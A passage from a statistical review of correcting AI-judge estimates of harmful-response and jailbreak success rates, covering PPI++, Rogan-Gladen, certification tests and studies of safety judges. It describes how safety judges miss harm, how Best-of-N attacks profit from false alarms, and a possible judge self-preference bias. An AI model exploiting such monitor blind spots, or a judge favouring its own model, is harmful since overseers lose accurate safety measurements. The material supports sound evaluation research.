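With the exact error rates, Rogan-Gladen recovers the 1%. But if the labelled sample puts specificity at 0.94, the result is

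(0.0575 + 0.94 − 1)/(0.94 + 0.80 − 1) = −0.3%

and if the sample puts it at 0.96, the result is 2.3%. An error of one point is normal here, because the standard error of specificity with 300 labels is 1.3 points. About three samples in ten would give a negative rate.

The next table repeats the earlier comparison of standard errors, in percentage points, for the same judge at both true rates.

| Method | True rate 10% | True rate 1% |
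|---|---|---|
| 300 human labels alone | 1.73 | 0.57 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 2.15 | 1.86 |
| PPI | 1.67 | 1.40 |
| PPI++ | 1.35 | 0.55 |

When the true rate of harm falls from 10% to 1%, Rogan-Gladen becomes hardly more precise, because most of its uncertainty comes from false alarms on harmless responses. The judge was worth using at 10%, but PPI++ now barely improves on the labels alone, because the squared correlation between verdicts and labels, ρ², has fallen from 0.46 to 0.10, although the judge's J is the same.

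Rare harms also limit what can be estimated from human labels. If 1% of responses are harmful, a random sample of 300 contains three harmful responses on average, and about one sample in twenty contains none. If the judge catches two of three, the 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from about 0.21 to 0.94. Three harmful responses in 300 also give a 95% interval for the true rate of about 0.3% to 2.9%. The usual formula, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, gives a lower limit below zero. If the sample contains no harmful responses, the same formula gives an interval of zero width at 0%, even though the true rate could easily be 1%.

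### What labelling by verdict offers

The evaluator can use the same 300 labels better by labelling all 115 flagged responses and a random 185 of the 1,885 that passed. People will confirm the 16 harmful responses among the flags, so the true rate among the 2,000 is at least 0.8%. The judge missed four other harmful responses, and in about two samples out of three, the 185 passed responses will include none of them.

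Even then, the labels set a useful upper limit. If none of 185 randomly chosen passed responses is harmful, we can be 95% confident that at most about 1.6% of all passed responses are, or roughly 30. The true overall rate then lies between 0.8% and 2.3%. The standard error over repeated samples is about 0.38 percentage points, compared with 0.57 for 300 random labels. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* weighted labels sampled by verdict to correct a measured hallucination rate.

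The upper limit is valid only because the labelled responses were drawn at random. The bounds by Choi and colleagues imply that, without random selection, the same labels would show only that between 16 and 1,716 of the 2,000 responses are harmful, since anywhere from none to all of the 1,700 unlabelled ones could be.

A harmful response found among the 185 stands for about ten in the full set and raises the estimate from 0.8% to 1.3%. Samples that miss such cases make both the rate and its uncertainty look too small. Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, found what seems to be this problem in credit-card data. Only 223 of 142,404 transactions were fraudulent, so a random 2.5% sample of transactions would include about five or six frauds. The 95% intervals contained the true rate 92% of the time when transactions were labelled at random, but only 63% to 82% of the time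 with three methods that let a model choose which transactions to label.

The likely cause is that the model was confident that some fraudulent transactions were legitimate. It gave 39 of the 223 fraudulent transactions a fraud probability below 1%, so the methods seldom selected them for labeling. On seven other data sets, the intervals were reliable, but Wu and colleagues' own method was less precise than random sampling on two of them. An evaluator who uses the judge's verdicts to choose which responses to label should therefore also label a large random sample of the responses that the judge passes, and should distrust the usual interval when that sample contains only one or two harmful responses.

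### When the judge reports no failures

In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automated check decided whether each test conversation passed, and an AI judge also scored it. In one batch of 100 conversations, the check reported no failures, but people who read them confirmed 23 distinct defects.

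When the raw rate is 0, the numerator of the Rogan-Gladen formula is specificity minus 1, so the corrected rate is zero or negative regardless of sensitivity. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no correction based on the check's results could have recovered the true rate. They also estimate that the system catches about one in five recurring problems. In one set of conversations, it caught two of nine, with an interval from 6% to 55%.

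The two results seem to describe different instruments. The 100 conversations include those where the system caught two of nine problems, so the one-in-five figure probably refers to the judge's log of low scores. The check never used those scores, and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule.

The judge had often described the defects. It noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 concerned the shopping cart or order confirmation, and the judge had marked 113 of those conversations down for "brand voice" because its rubric had no category for such defects. It did the same with problems like the one in a test scenario where a customer mentions a dairy allergy and then confirms the order anyway. So the zero came mainly from a poor rubric and a check that ignored it, and a more capable judge model would not have changed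 the result.

Zero flags can be informative. If a judge had a known sensitivity of 0.20 on these conversations and never raised false alarms, zero flags in 100 would put the raw flag rate below about 3% and the true rate below about 15%. But nobody had measured the check's sensitivity to such defects, and by design it was close to zero. Human labels for a random sample would still have worked, because PPI and PPI++ both reduce to the estimate from the human labels alone when the judge never flags anything.

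Those labels would probably have undercounted defects as well. Two people independently read the same 80 conversations, and one reported defects in 15 of them while the other reported defects in 9. In seven of their eight disagreements, one reader had missed a real defect.

### Bounding the judge's error rates

When there are few labels, estimates of a judge's error rates can be absurd. One proposed remedy is to rule out implausible values. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) allow the two error rates to vary only within limits, and estimate the true rate, sensitivity and specificity together by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make all the observed labels and verdicts most probable.

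The limits come from the human-labelled sample. If the judge caught two of the three harmful responses in that sample, for instance, the method restricts the judge's sensitivity to a 75% interval of about 0.35 to 0.84. More labels narrow the interval.

On SafeRLHF, a data set of safe and unsafe responses, the limits reduced the mean squared error by about 9%, roughly what 10% more labels would achieve. A second version, which groups responses by the judge's confidence and sets separate limits for each group, reduced the error by more than 30% when labels were scarce. Fisch and others had already shown that grouping helps ordinary PPI, but this version also beat the grouped form of PPI++.

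Limiting the error rates introduces some bias. If the limits exclude the judge's true error rates, grading more responses won't remove the bias, and ordinary maximum likelihood eventually does better. Shen and colleagues derived the size of the bias for the simpler case where the evaluator fixes each error rate at a single value. A mistake in specificity then biases the estimate (1 − θ)/θ times as much as an equal mistake in sensitivity, or 99 times as much when the true rate θ is 1%. In the example above, fixing specificity at 0.94 instead of 0.95 would lower the estimate by about half a point, or half the true rate.

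The theory doesn't cover the full method, which uses the same labels both to set the limits and to estimate the rate. The method also assumes that the judge errs at the same rates on labelled and unlabelled responses, so it can't correct error rates taken from another model or another type of attack.

### Testing whether a rate is below a limit

Sometimes an evaluator only needs to know whether a model's rate of harmful responses is below some limit, such as 2%. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) designed a test for this in *Noisy but Valid*. The test assumes that the model's true rate is at or above the limit, and certifies the model only if the judge's raw rate is too low for that assumption to be plausible.

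The evaluator first calculates the raw rate that a model exactly at the limit would have:

p_L = L·q1 + (1 − L)(1 − q0)

The model passes if its measured raw rate is below

p_L − 1.645·√[p_L(1 − p_L)/M + L²·q1(1 − q1)/n1 + (1 − L)²·q0(1 − q0)/n0]

As before, M is the number of responses that only the judge graded, and n1 and n0 are the numbers of responses that people labelled harmful and harmless. The factor 1.645 is meant to ensure that a model at the limit has at most a 5% chance of being certified. The margin grows when labels are scarce, so the test is stricter when less is known about the judge.

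With the example judge, 300 labels and a limit of 2%, p_L is 6.5% and the threshold is 4.1%. But this judge flags 5% of harmless responses, so even a model that produced no harmful responses would have a raw rate of 5% and would usually fail. With the human labels alone, a model with a true rate of 1% would pass about one time in five, when at most one of the 300 labelled responses was harmful.

Feng and colleagues prove that, with large samples, their test is more likely than human labels alone to certify a model that is truly below the limit only if

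J² > [L²·q1(1 − q1)/θ + (1 − L)²·q0(1 − q0)/(1 − θ)]/[θ(1 − θ)]

For this judge, J² is 0.56. At a true rate of 20% and a limit of 25%, the right-hand side is 0.52, so the judge narrowly qualifies. At a true rate of 1% and a limit of 2%, the right-hand side is 5.3, which is out of reach because J² cannot exceed 1. A better judge lowers the right-hand side, but one with a sensitivity of 0.95 would still need a specificity of at least about 0.993 to qualify.

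In experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe responses, the test kept false certifications near 5%. Tests based on PPI usually certified more of the models that deserved it. Feng and colleagues still prefer their own test because it estimates the judge's error rates explicitly, so an evaluator can see whether the judge is good enough. A test given the exact error rates did better than any practical method, so a large part of the difficulty is estimating them.

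The 5% guarantee is also only approximate. The proof adds an error term that shrinks with the square root of the number of harmful examples, and with three examples it could be large. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the normal approximation may not hold when failures are rare, and suggest exact binomial intervals instead.

### Ranking models when past votes decide what people label

The remaining remedy is for comparing many models. Platforms such as Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) choose which two models to show a user partly from earlier votes, for example by showing close rivals more often. PPI++ assumes that people label a random sample, so this practice can bias its estimates. Collecting votes at random would avoid this bias but waste scarce human votes. In October 2026, the statistical uncertainty on Arena's mathematics leaderboard was so large that the top model's true rank could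 have been anywhere from 1 to 29.

In *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) weight each vote by one divided by the probability that the platform would choose that pair of models. A vote on a pair with a 2% chance of being chosen counts five times as much as a vote on a pair with a 10% chance. Their method, PP-Rank, then adds the judge's predictions on prompts without votes and, like PPI++, weights them by how useful they are. The method doesn't require the judge to have the same error rates on every pair, because people vote on all of them.

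The test of PP-Rank used ten models, 10,000 votes and another 30,000 prompts that only the judge had graded. The platform usually showed two of the five leading models and chose a pair at random 10% of the time. The table gives the share of 90% intervals that contained the true difference between two models, for the pair with the lowest share out of all 45.

| Method | Mostly leading models | Nearly uniform choice of pairs |
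|---|---|---|
| Judge only | 0% | 0% |
| PPI++ | 0% | 86% |
| Weighted votes alone | 88% | 88% |
| PP-Rank | 88% | 87% |

PP-Rank also reduced the mean squared error of the models' scores by 36% compared with weighted votes alone. In a separate test, the platform concentrated on pairs that could settle which model was best. PP-Rank established the best model in 74% of trials, compared with 52% for weighted votes alone. However, the votes came from a reward model, a program that scores responses, and real voters may disagree with a judge in less regular ways.

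The method requires the platform to know the probability with which it chose each pair and to give every pair some minimum chance of selection. Its way of choosing pairs must also stabilize over time, and people's preferences must stay the same. The method could not use past votes from a platform that did not record its selection probabilities.

A good judge lets the platform lower the minimum chance and show expensive models less often. In a fully simulated test with four models, this reduced costs by 53% when the judge knew the true probability of each preference, by 14% when its predictions were half wrong, and by almost nothing when they were useless. Sargent and colleagues also proved that the minimum can't fall to zero while human preferences remain partly unpredictable. If people stop voting on a pair, no judge can replace the missing votes without a loss of precision.

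## How accurate each route is in safety evaluations

No published study seems to have improved a judge, corrected its totals statistically, and compared both results with human labels on the same safety data. Evaluations usually take only one route. For instance, *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) applies the Rogan-Gladen correction to its rates of hallucinated medical answers, with error bars from 10,000 simulations. The two routes therefore have to be compared indirectly, and the closest thing to a direct test is a set of responses that both people and several judges have graded.

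### Better judges and corrected totals on the same responses

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Such judges usually produce an attack success rate, the share of these prompts, or of the harmful requests behind them, that get a harmful response. Five of the six ran on the same language model, so the differences between those five came from their procedures. JailbreakBench's judge gives one overall verdict. StrongReject checks for a refusal, then rates how specific and convincing the response is. JADES splits the harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores how well the response answers each one.

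One of the two data sets, JailMeter-Eva, contains 330 responses, none of them plain refusals. People judged 73 of them to be successful attacks, a true rate of 22.1%. The following counts are calculated from Mu's percentages.

| Judge | Misses | False alarms | Raw rate | Raw rate × precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 18 | 30 | 25.8% | 16.7% |
| StrongReject | 8 | 15 | 24.2% | 19.7% |
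| JADES | 6 | 10 | 23.3% | 20.3% |

JADES made 16 wrong verdicts and JailbreakBench's judge made 48, but JADES's raw rate was only 2.5 percentage points lower because each judge's misses and false alarms partly cancel out.

To compare this with the statistical route, suppose people had labelled only a random 100 of the 330 responses and the evaluator used PPI++ to estimate the rate for all 330. The standard error would be about 2.8 percentage points with JailbreakBench's judge, 1.8 with JADES and 3.5 with the human labels alone. The uncorrected JADES rate was off by 1.2 points, so on this data set the better judge without any labels was more accurate than the weaker judge would typically be with 100 labels.

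But an evaluator without labels could not have known that. The error was small partly because of the mix of responses. If the true rate had been 5% and the judges had erred at the same rates, JADES would have reported 8.3% and JailbreakBench's judge 14.9%. The labels are also somewhat uncertain, since Mu gives no figure for agreement among the people who labelled JailMeter-Eva. The team that developed JADES also built the other data set, but JADES came first on both.

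### When an attack profits from false alarms

Safety judges did far worse in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. Schwinn and colleagues ran five attack methods on four open models, using 100 harmful requests, and collected human labels for 6,642 responses. They then tested four judges on 2,746 of these responses, chosen so that each combination of model and attack had equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. On average, the judges were only slightly more accurate than random guessing. The HarmBench classifier, for example, was right on 45% of one model's responses to plain harmful requests and on 58% of another's.

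On balanced data, Youden's J is twice the accuracy minus 1, so an accuracy of 58% means a J of 0.16. A Rogan-Gladen correction is too unstable to be useful at that value. Changing the judges' thresholds did not help either. On responses from Llama-3.1-8B, the judge JailJudge scored a random harmful response higher than a random harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack, compared with 50% expected by chance.

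Schwinn and colleagues had people label only the responses that another judge, a trained version of StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful, so the 6,642 responses were not a random sample. They report 1,437 harmful responses and 5,205 harmless ones but swap the percentages, giving 78% as harmful and 22% as harmless. The counts fit the rest of the paper. People rated harm from 1 to 5, with 3 or more counting as harmful, and each rating was less common than the one below it. The top three ratings could therefore make up at most 60% of the responses, which rules out 78%. The correct share of harmful responses is 22%, so nearly four in five of StrongREJECT's flags were false alarms.

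To correct for the judge's false positives, Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each attack's success rate by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that are right. In one comparison, this correction moved Best-of-N, which makes up to 10,000 attempts, from the highest success rate to the lowest. Much of its apparent success had come from giving the judge many chances to make a mistake.

Precision correction removes only false alarms. The share of responses that the judge flags correctly is the true rate times the sensitivity:

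raw rate × precision = θ·q1

The precision-corrected rate is therefore too low whenever the judge misses a successful attack. For JailbreakBench's judge in Mu's data, precision correction would have lowered the rate from 25.8% to 16.7%, moving it further from the true 22.1%. Precision correction can also rank attacks in the wrong order. Suppose one attack succeeds 20% of the time and the judge catches half of its successes, while another succeeds 15% of the time and the judge catches nine-tenths. Their corrected rates are 10% and 13.5%, so the weaker attack looks stronger. No human labelled the responses that StrongREJECT passed, so the study can't show whether this happened.

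Schwinn and colleagues also recommend collecting several flagged responses for each harmful request instead of stopping at the first. If 22% of flags are right and the errors are independent, the chance that the model produced at least one harmful response is 22% with one flag, 71% with five, and 92% with ten. But the errors may well be correlated. If a request tends to draw harmless responses that look harmful, all ten flags could be wrong for the same reason.

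### How selection can make judges look worse

Labelling only flagged responses probably also lowered the judges' measured accuracy. It removed the easy cases, such as plain refusals, and the only harmless responses left were those one judge had already wrongly flagged.

The running example shows how large this effect can be. The judge flags 250 of 2,000 responses, 160 correctly and 90 incorrectly. Suppose a second judge has the same sensitivity and specificity but makes many of the same mistakes. Among those 250 responses, it flags 150 of the 160 harmful ones and 60 of the 90 harmless ones. The second judge is right on 93.5% of all 2,000 responses, but on only 64% of a sample drawn from the 250 with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses.

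A comparison between studies also suggests that selection lowered the judges' accuracy. The HarmBench classifier did no better than chance in Schwinn and colleagues' study, but it agreed with people on 88.3% of responses in Mu's other data set, which includes refusals. Selection may not explain the whole gap, because the two studies used different attacks, models and definitions of harm. The chance-level result shows that these four judges could not reliably tell StrongREJECT's correct flags from its false alarms, but not that they would be useless on a random sample.

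Combining the judges did not solve the problem. Their average scores had no clear correlation with human ratings, and on some requests they were almost unanimously wrong. When all the other judges misjudged a response, the remaining judge usually did too, and one judge was right on only 17% of such responses.

Keeping only the 41 requests that were easiest to judge raised average accuracy to 70%. Some of that gain may be luck, since Schwinn and colleagues picked the requests using the same labels they used to measure accuracy. Dropping the hard requests also changes what the evaluation measures, because a model might be more dangerous on those requests.

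### When the judge mostly misses harm

Judges can also err in the other direction. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, tested a safety training method and used GPT-4o-mini to decide which responses were harmful. To check the judge, two of the authors labelled 100 responses it had flagged and 100 it had passed, without seeing its verdicts or knowing which model had written each response.

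| | People say harmful | People say harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Judge flagged | 99 | 1 |
| Judge passed | 13 | 87 |

The judge agreed with people on 93% of the responses, but 13 of its 14 errors were missed harm. How much this matters depends on how many responses the judge passes. Suppose the judge flags 10% of a model's responses. If these shares apply, 99% of the flagged responses are harmful and so are 13% of the passed ones:

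0.10 × 0.99 + 0.90 × 0.13 = 0.099 + 0.117 = 21.6%

The true rate would be more than twice the raw rate. Allowing for chance in the 13 misses gives a range of about 17% to 29%. At a raw rate of 90%, the same calculation gives 90.4%, so the misses would barely change the estimate.

Kumar and colleagues sampled by the judge's verdict, so the counts in the table need to be weighted, which an evaluator could easily overlook. With the right weights for a raw rate of 10%, the judge's sensitivity is only 0.46. Without weights, the table gives a sensitivity of 99/112, or 0.88, and a specificity of 87/88, or 0.99. The Rogan-Gladen estimator would then turn the raw rate of 10% into 10.2%, and the judge would seem to need no correction.

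The 21.6% figure is an illustration, not an estimate for any particular model, because the sample pooled responses from models with and without safety training. The responses a judge passes may well include more harmful ones when the model has had no safety training.

This uncertainty also affects the study's main result. Averaged over three models and three benchmarks, the new training method lowered the harmful rate from 23.5% to 9.9%, a drop of 13.6 points. Kumar and colleagues argue that the real improvement is probably larger, because the judge misses more harm where there is more of it. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are 0.88 and 0.99 under both training methods, the corrected drop is 15.6 points. But if 13% of passed responses are harmful under both methods, the rates become 33.2% and 21.5%, and the drop is only 11.7 points. The new method looks better either way, but measuring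 by how much would require separate labels for each method.

Using a more capable model as the judge would not have helped. On the same 200 responses, Claude Sonnet 5 agreed with people 82% of the time, compared with 91% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and 93% for GPT-4o-mini.

*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (Said and Sani, 2025) tested three models with harmful requests in English and Hausa. Its judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled 64.8% of 1,440 responses harmful. Here too, experts found more misses (26) than false alarms (10) in a random sample of 270. The judge had therefore flagged 16 too few, or 5.9% of the sample. Adding this to the raw rate, as PPI does, gives about 71%, with a 95% interval of roughly 66% to 75%. Multiplying the raw rate by the judge's precision of 94.4% would instead have lowered it to 61.2%.

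Said and Sani report a false negative rate of 9.6% and a false positive rate of 3.7%, but these are shares of all 270 responses. Their precision figure implies that the judge missed 26 of about 195 harmful responses and wrongly flagged 10 of about 75 harmless ones, so both error rates were about 13%. The judge still undercounted harmful responses because they were much more common than harmless ones.

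When a judge misses most of the harm, a correction can show that the raw rate is far too low, but not by how much. Zhang and colleagues, who studied the agent that takes coffee orders, estimated the true defect rate for a reported rate of 10%, assuming the check caught only about one defect in five. Small changes in the assumed error rates moved the estimated true rate from 29% to 56%.

### Grading against a reference system

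An evaluator who can't trust a judge's absolute rates might still hope to compare models. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, from the industry consortium MLCommons. They sent 264 harmful prompts to eight open models, once in plain form and once disguised by known attacks. A panel of AI judges labelled 11.08% of the responses unsafe without an attack and 18.65% with one.

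Compared with 859 human-labelled responses, the panel missed 16.4% of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. Maple and colleagues chose a panel that rarely missed harm and accepted more false alarms in return. If those error rates applied to every response, they would have these effects:

| True rate | Correct flags | False alarms | Raw rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 37.9% | 37.9% |
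| 5% | 4.2% | 36.0% | 40.2% |
| 20% | 16.7% | 30.3% | 47.0% |

However, the error rates can't have applied to every response. If they had, even a perfectly safe model would have a raw rate of 37.9%, and the benchmark's totals are far below that. A Rogan-Gladen correction would turn both totals into large negative numbers. The panel must have raised false alarms less often on the benchmark than on the labelled responses, perhaps because the benchmark contained more plain refusals, which are easy to judge.

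The labelled responses came from only 15 prompts, and one person labelled all but 40 of the responses. Maple and colleagues also used these labels to choose the panel, which tends to make its error rates look lower than they are. The panel's true error rates on the benchmark are therefore unknown.

Maple and colleagues warn against treating the absolute rates as precise, and grade each model by dividing its unsafe rate by that of a fixed reference model. A model with less than half the reference rate is "very good", one with about the same rate is "good", and one with at least three times the rate is "poor". They expect the division to remove some of the error that all models share, but acknowledge that errors may differ between models, attacks and types of harm.

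But even if the judge has the same error rates on both models, they cancel in a ratio only if it never flags a safe response, because only then is the raw rate a fixed fraction of the true rate. Suppose the reference model's true rate is 5% and another model's is 20%, which is four times as high and should get a "poor". With the error rates in the table, the second model's raw rate is only 1.17 times the reference model's (47.0% against 40.2%), so it would get a "good". The top grade, "excellent", requires a raw rate of at most 0.1%, so even a perfectly safe model could get it only if the judges wrongly flagged no more than one safe response in a thousand.

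If the error rates are equal and known, the evaluator can fix the ratio by subtracting the false-alarm rate from both raw rates:

(47.0 − 37.9)/(40.2 − 37.9) = 4.0

Calculating the ratio doesn't require knowing the judge's sensitivity, because sensitivity affects both models equally. But the ratio depends heavily on the estimated false-alarm rate. If that estimate is one percentage point too low, the ratio is 3.1, and if it is one point too high, the ratio is 6.3.

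Comparing the same model with and without attacks also requires equal error rates in both conditions. Three of the larger models had lower unsafe rates under attack than without one. If the panel was better than chance and its error rates were the same in both conditions, those models did behave more safely under attack. But Maple and colleagues suggest that the panel may have failed to understand some disguised responses, which would make attacks look less effective than they were. Human labels for both conditions would help settle this.

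### When error rates differ by topic or model

AI judges' error rates can differ between domains. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) checked a panel of three AI judges against 600 human labels. The panel agreed with the human labels on 89.0% of the responses, but it missed 33% of the successful attacks in biology, compared with 11.4% in cybersecurity.

Suppose 20% of attacks truly succeed in both biology and cybersecurity, and the judges make no false alarms. The raw rates would be 13.4% in biology and 17.7% in cybersecurity. Correcting both with the average sensitivity of 0.78 would give about 17% and 23%, so the overall average would be right but biology would still look safer. Using a separate sensitivity for each field would fix this, but it requires enough labelled successes in each. The labellers were not experts in these fields, so they may have misjudged some biology responses.

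The judge's errors may also depend on which model wrote the response. Said and Sani had GPT-4o regrade 150 of their responses. The Gemini judge rated 26% of Gemini 3 Pro's responses safe, while GPT-4o rated 18% safe. Both judges rated 40% of Claude 4.5 Opus's responses safe. The 8-point gap on Gemini's responses looks like self-preference, though it amounts to only four responses if the 150 were evenly divided among the three models.

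### Confident misses

Many systems use a cheap judge for most responses and send only the doubtful ones to a stronger judge. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) tested this arrangement with Jev, a commercial judge that returns the probability that a response is harmful. If Jev was less than 93% confident in its verdict, the response went to a stronger judge.

On a public set of human-labelled responses, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful ones, or 11.2%. It never confidently flagged a harmless one. Those 30 misses would not have reached the stronger judge. Two other safety classifiers each missed about half of the same 30, although one of them would have missed only about three if its errors were independent of Jev's. Raising the confidence threshold to 99% reduced the confident misses to 1.9% of the harmful responses, but increased the share of responses sent to the stronger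 judge from 19.4% to 63%.

Lee, Moon and colleagues then had two people label 200 responses from a model they had trained with Jev's probabilities as the reward. Three judges graded the same responses. The doubtful group contained 9 harmful and 31 harmless responses, and people found 10 harmful responses among those Jev had confidently passed.

| Judge | Doubtful: harmful caught | Doubtful: harmless wrongly flagged | Confident misses caught |
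|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7 of 9 | 58.1% | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8 of 9 | 25.8% | 1 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | not reported | not reported | 1 of 10 |

On the doubtful responses, replacing GPT-4o-mini with the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol would raise J from about 0.20 to 0.63, mostly by reducing false alarms. On the confident misses, the two newest models each caught only one of ten, and it was the same one. With only ten cases, a strong judge's true catch rate could be as high as 40%, but the result suggests that sending more responses to a better model would leave much of this harm undetected.

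It is also unclear whether these ten responses were harmful. The two annotators agreed poorly over the whole sample (a kappa of 0.21), and they never both labeled any one of these ten harmful. For most disagreements, one designated annotator chose the final label. Some of the judges' apparent failure to detect harm may therefore reflect disagreement about how bad a response must be to count as harmful.

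### Which errors each route can remove

A better judge mainly corrects cases that the weaker judge misjudged even though the text contained enough information to decide. Breaking a harmful request into parts helped in Mu's comparison, and a stronger model cut false alarms on Jev's doubtful cases. But a newer or larger model is not always better, as Claude Sonnet 5's 82% agreement shows, and an evaluator needs human labels to check whether it is.

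Human labels are also the only reliable way to find harm that all the available judges miss, and to learn whether a total is too high or too low. Labeling only flagged responses could expose Best-of-N's false successes, but not the 13 misses in the check by Kumar and colleagues. With human labels for a random sample of the responses being measured, PPI++ can correct the total even if every judge misses the same kind of harm.

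Neither route fixes an unclear standard. Schwinn and colleagues looked for an intent to comply, while StrongReject gives more weight to whether an answer is specific and convincing, so a response can count as a success under only one of the two standards. If two annotators disagree about what is harmful, as in the test of Jev, a statistical correction only moves the total towards the view of whoever set the final label.

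The number of attempts is part of the standard too. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives the example of an attack with a 1% chance of success on each independent attempt. Its chance of succeeding at least once is 1% with one attempt, 60% with 90 and 98% with 400. Two evaluators using a perfect judge could therefore correctly report success rates of 1% and 98% for the same attack on the same model.

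## Dividing the budget between a better judge and more human labels

An evaluator with a limited budget can spend it on improving the judge, on human labels for the correction, or on both. With a better judge, the correction needs fewer human labels to reach the same precision.

In the usual example, a model gives 2,000 responses, 10% of them harmful, and people label a random 300. The original judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. Suppose changes to its prompt raise these to 0.85 and 0.97. The table shows typical errors in percentage points. The total error is the root-mean-square error, √(systematic² + random²). The last column gives the total error if only 1% of responses are harmful.

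| Method | Systematic error | Random error | Total error | Total error at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original judge, uncorrected | 2.5 | 0.74 | 2.6 | 4.8 |
| Improved judge, uncorrected | 1.2 | 0.71 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| 300 human labels alone | 0 | 1.73 | 1.7 | 0.57 |
| Original judge with PPI++ | 0 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 0.55 |
| Improved judge with PPI++ | 0 | 1.20 | 1.2 | 0.53 |

The improved judge's raw rate is 0.1 × 0.85 + 0.9 × 0.03, or 11.2%, so its systematic error is 1.2 points. The random error from grading 2,000 responses is √(0.112 × 0.888/2,000), or 0.71 points. The total error is √(1.2² + 0.71²), or 1.4 points.

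With PPI++, the judge affects the precision of the estimate only through ρ², the squared correlation between its verdicts and the human labels. The prompt changes raise ρ² from 0.46 to 0.61. The formula for the effective number of labels then gives about 620 for the 300 human labels, up from 495, so the standard error is √(0.09/620), or 1.2 points.

At a true rate of 10%, the improved judge's uncorrected estimate is more accurate than an estimate from 300 human labels alone. At a true rate of 1%, the judge's expected estimate is 0.01 × 0.85 + 0.99 × 0.03, or 3.8%, almost four times the true rate, and the human labels are far more accurate.

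### Labels spent on tuning

The table doesn't count the labelled examples an evaluator usually needs to find the prompt changes, and those examples can't be reused for the correction. If 100 of the 300 labels go into tuning, the improved judge has a standard error of 1.43 points with the remaining 200, which is worse than the original judge's 1.35 points with all 300. For a single evaluation of this size, tuning reduces the standard error only if it takes fewer than about 70 labels.

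The calculation changes when the judge will be used again. With two evaluations and 600 labels in total, an evaluator could use 100 to tune the judge and 250 to correct each result. Both standard errors would be about 1.30 points, provided the judge's improvement also holds for the second model.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests that evaluators who adjust prompts and settings use two to five items for exploration, 70–80% of the rest for tuning and 20–30% for the final result. This split is mainly meant for getting the best performance out of the model under test. Applied to 300 human labels, it would leave only 60 to 90 for the correction, and the standard error would be 2.0 to 2.5 points, worse than using all 300 labels without a judge. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute size of the tuning set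 usually matters more.

Tuning can also make the judge worse in a way that a narrow test misses. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) gave judges increasingly strict instructions not to favour answers for their citations. Stricter prompts could stop worse answers with citations from winning, but some judges then declared ties even when the plain answer was better. With the strictest prompt, on questions from the HotpotQA data set, the share of such pairs in which the judge picked the better plain answer fell by 89 percentage points for Claude and 98 for GPT-5.5. An evaluator who checked only whether worse answers with citations still won would have counted the prompt as a success.

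Money can go into a stronger judge model instead. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) compared using a frontier model with correcting a cheap judge's bias, on the task of finding the best few items in a set through pairwise comparisons. Correcting the cheap judge cost less for the same recall, which is the share of the best items found. The frontier judge did reach perfect recall, for about $0.42, so it was worth its price for the last few points of recall. The comparison may come out differently if prices change.

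Adding judges to a panel is usually a poor use of the budget. Kohli's panel of nine judges was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and the first five alone were equivalent to about 2.0.

### Why a close result can't show that it is close

At a true rate of 10%, the improved judge's uncorrected result is off by 1.4 points, but the evaluator can't learn this from the verdicts. The usual 95% interval around the raw rate allows only for random error, so in this example it would contain the true rate about 60% of the time.

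The judge's rate of agreement with people isn't enough to determine the true rate. The improved judge is right on 95.8% of the responses, so a raw rate of 11.2% could mean a true rate anywhere from 7.0%, if all of its errors were false alarms, to 15.4%, if all of them were misses. More generally, *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that a judge that agrees with the truth on a share r of responses can be biased by as much as 1 − r in either direction. Without further information, it can reliably rank two models only if their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r). To separate models that are two points apart, agreement would have to exceed 99% for each of them.

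A judge can reverse the ranking of models that are more accurate than it is. Suppose a judge answers 100 yes-or-no questions, gets 80 right, and grades other models by whether they agree with its answers. Model A gets the same 80 right and 5 more, and model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more. Each extra correct answer is marked wrong because it disagrees with the judge's, so A scores 95% and B scores 85%, although their true scores are 85% and 95%.

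Dorner and colleagues produced this reversal on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, by using GPT-4's answers as the key. They compared Claude Sonnet with hypothetical versions of it that had some of its wrong answers corrected. With real models, the effect was weaker but still serious. When the key came from Llama 3 70B, which got 79% of the questions right, the ten best models were ranked badly out of order.

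### When a judge is worth using

Arawjo used simulations to measure how many human labels a judge saves after a PPI correction. The table gives the approximate results by ρ².

| ρ² | Each human label is worth | Matching Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | as little as 1.06 labels | 0.43 |
| 0.4 | 1.57 labels on average, at least 1.36 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 2.3 labels | not given |

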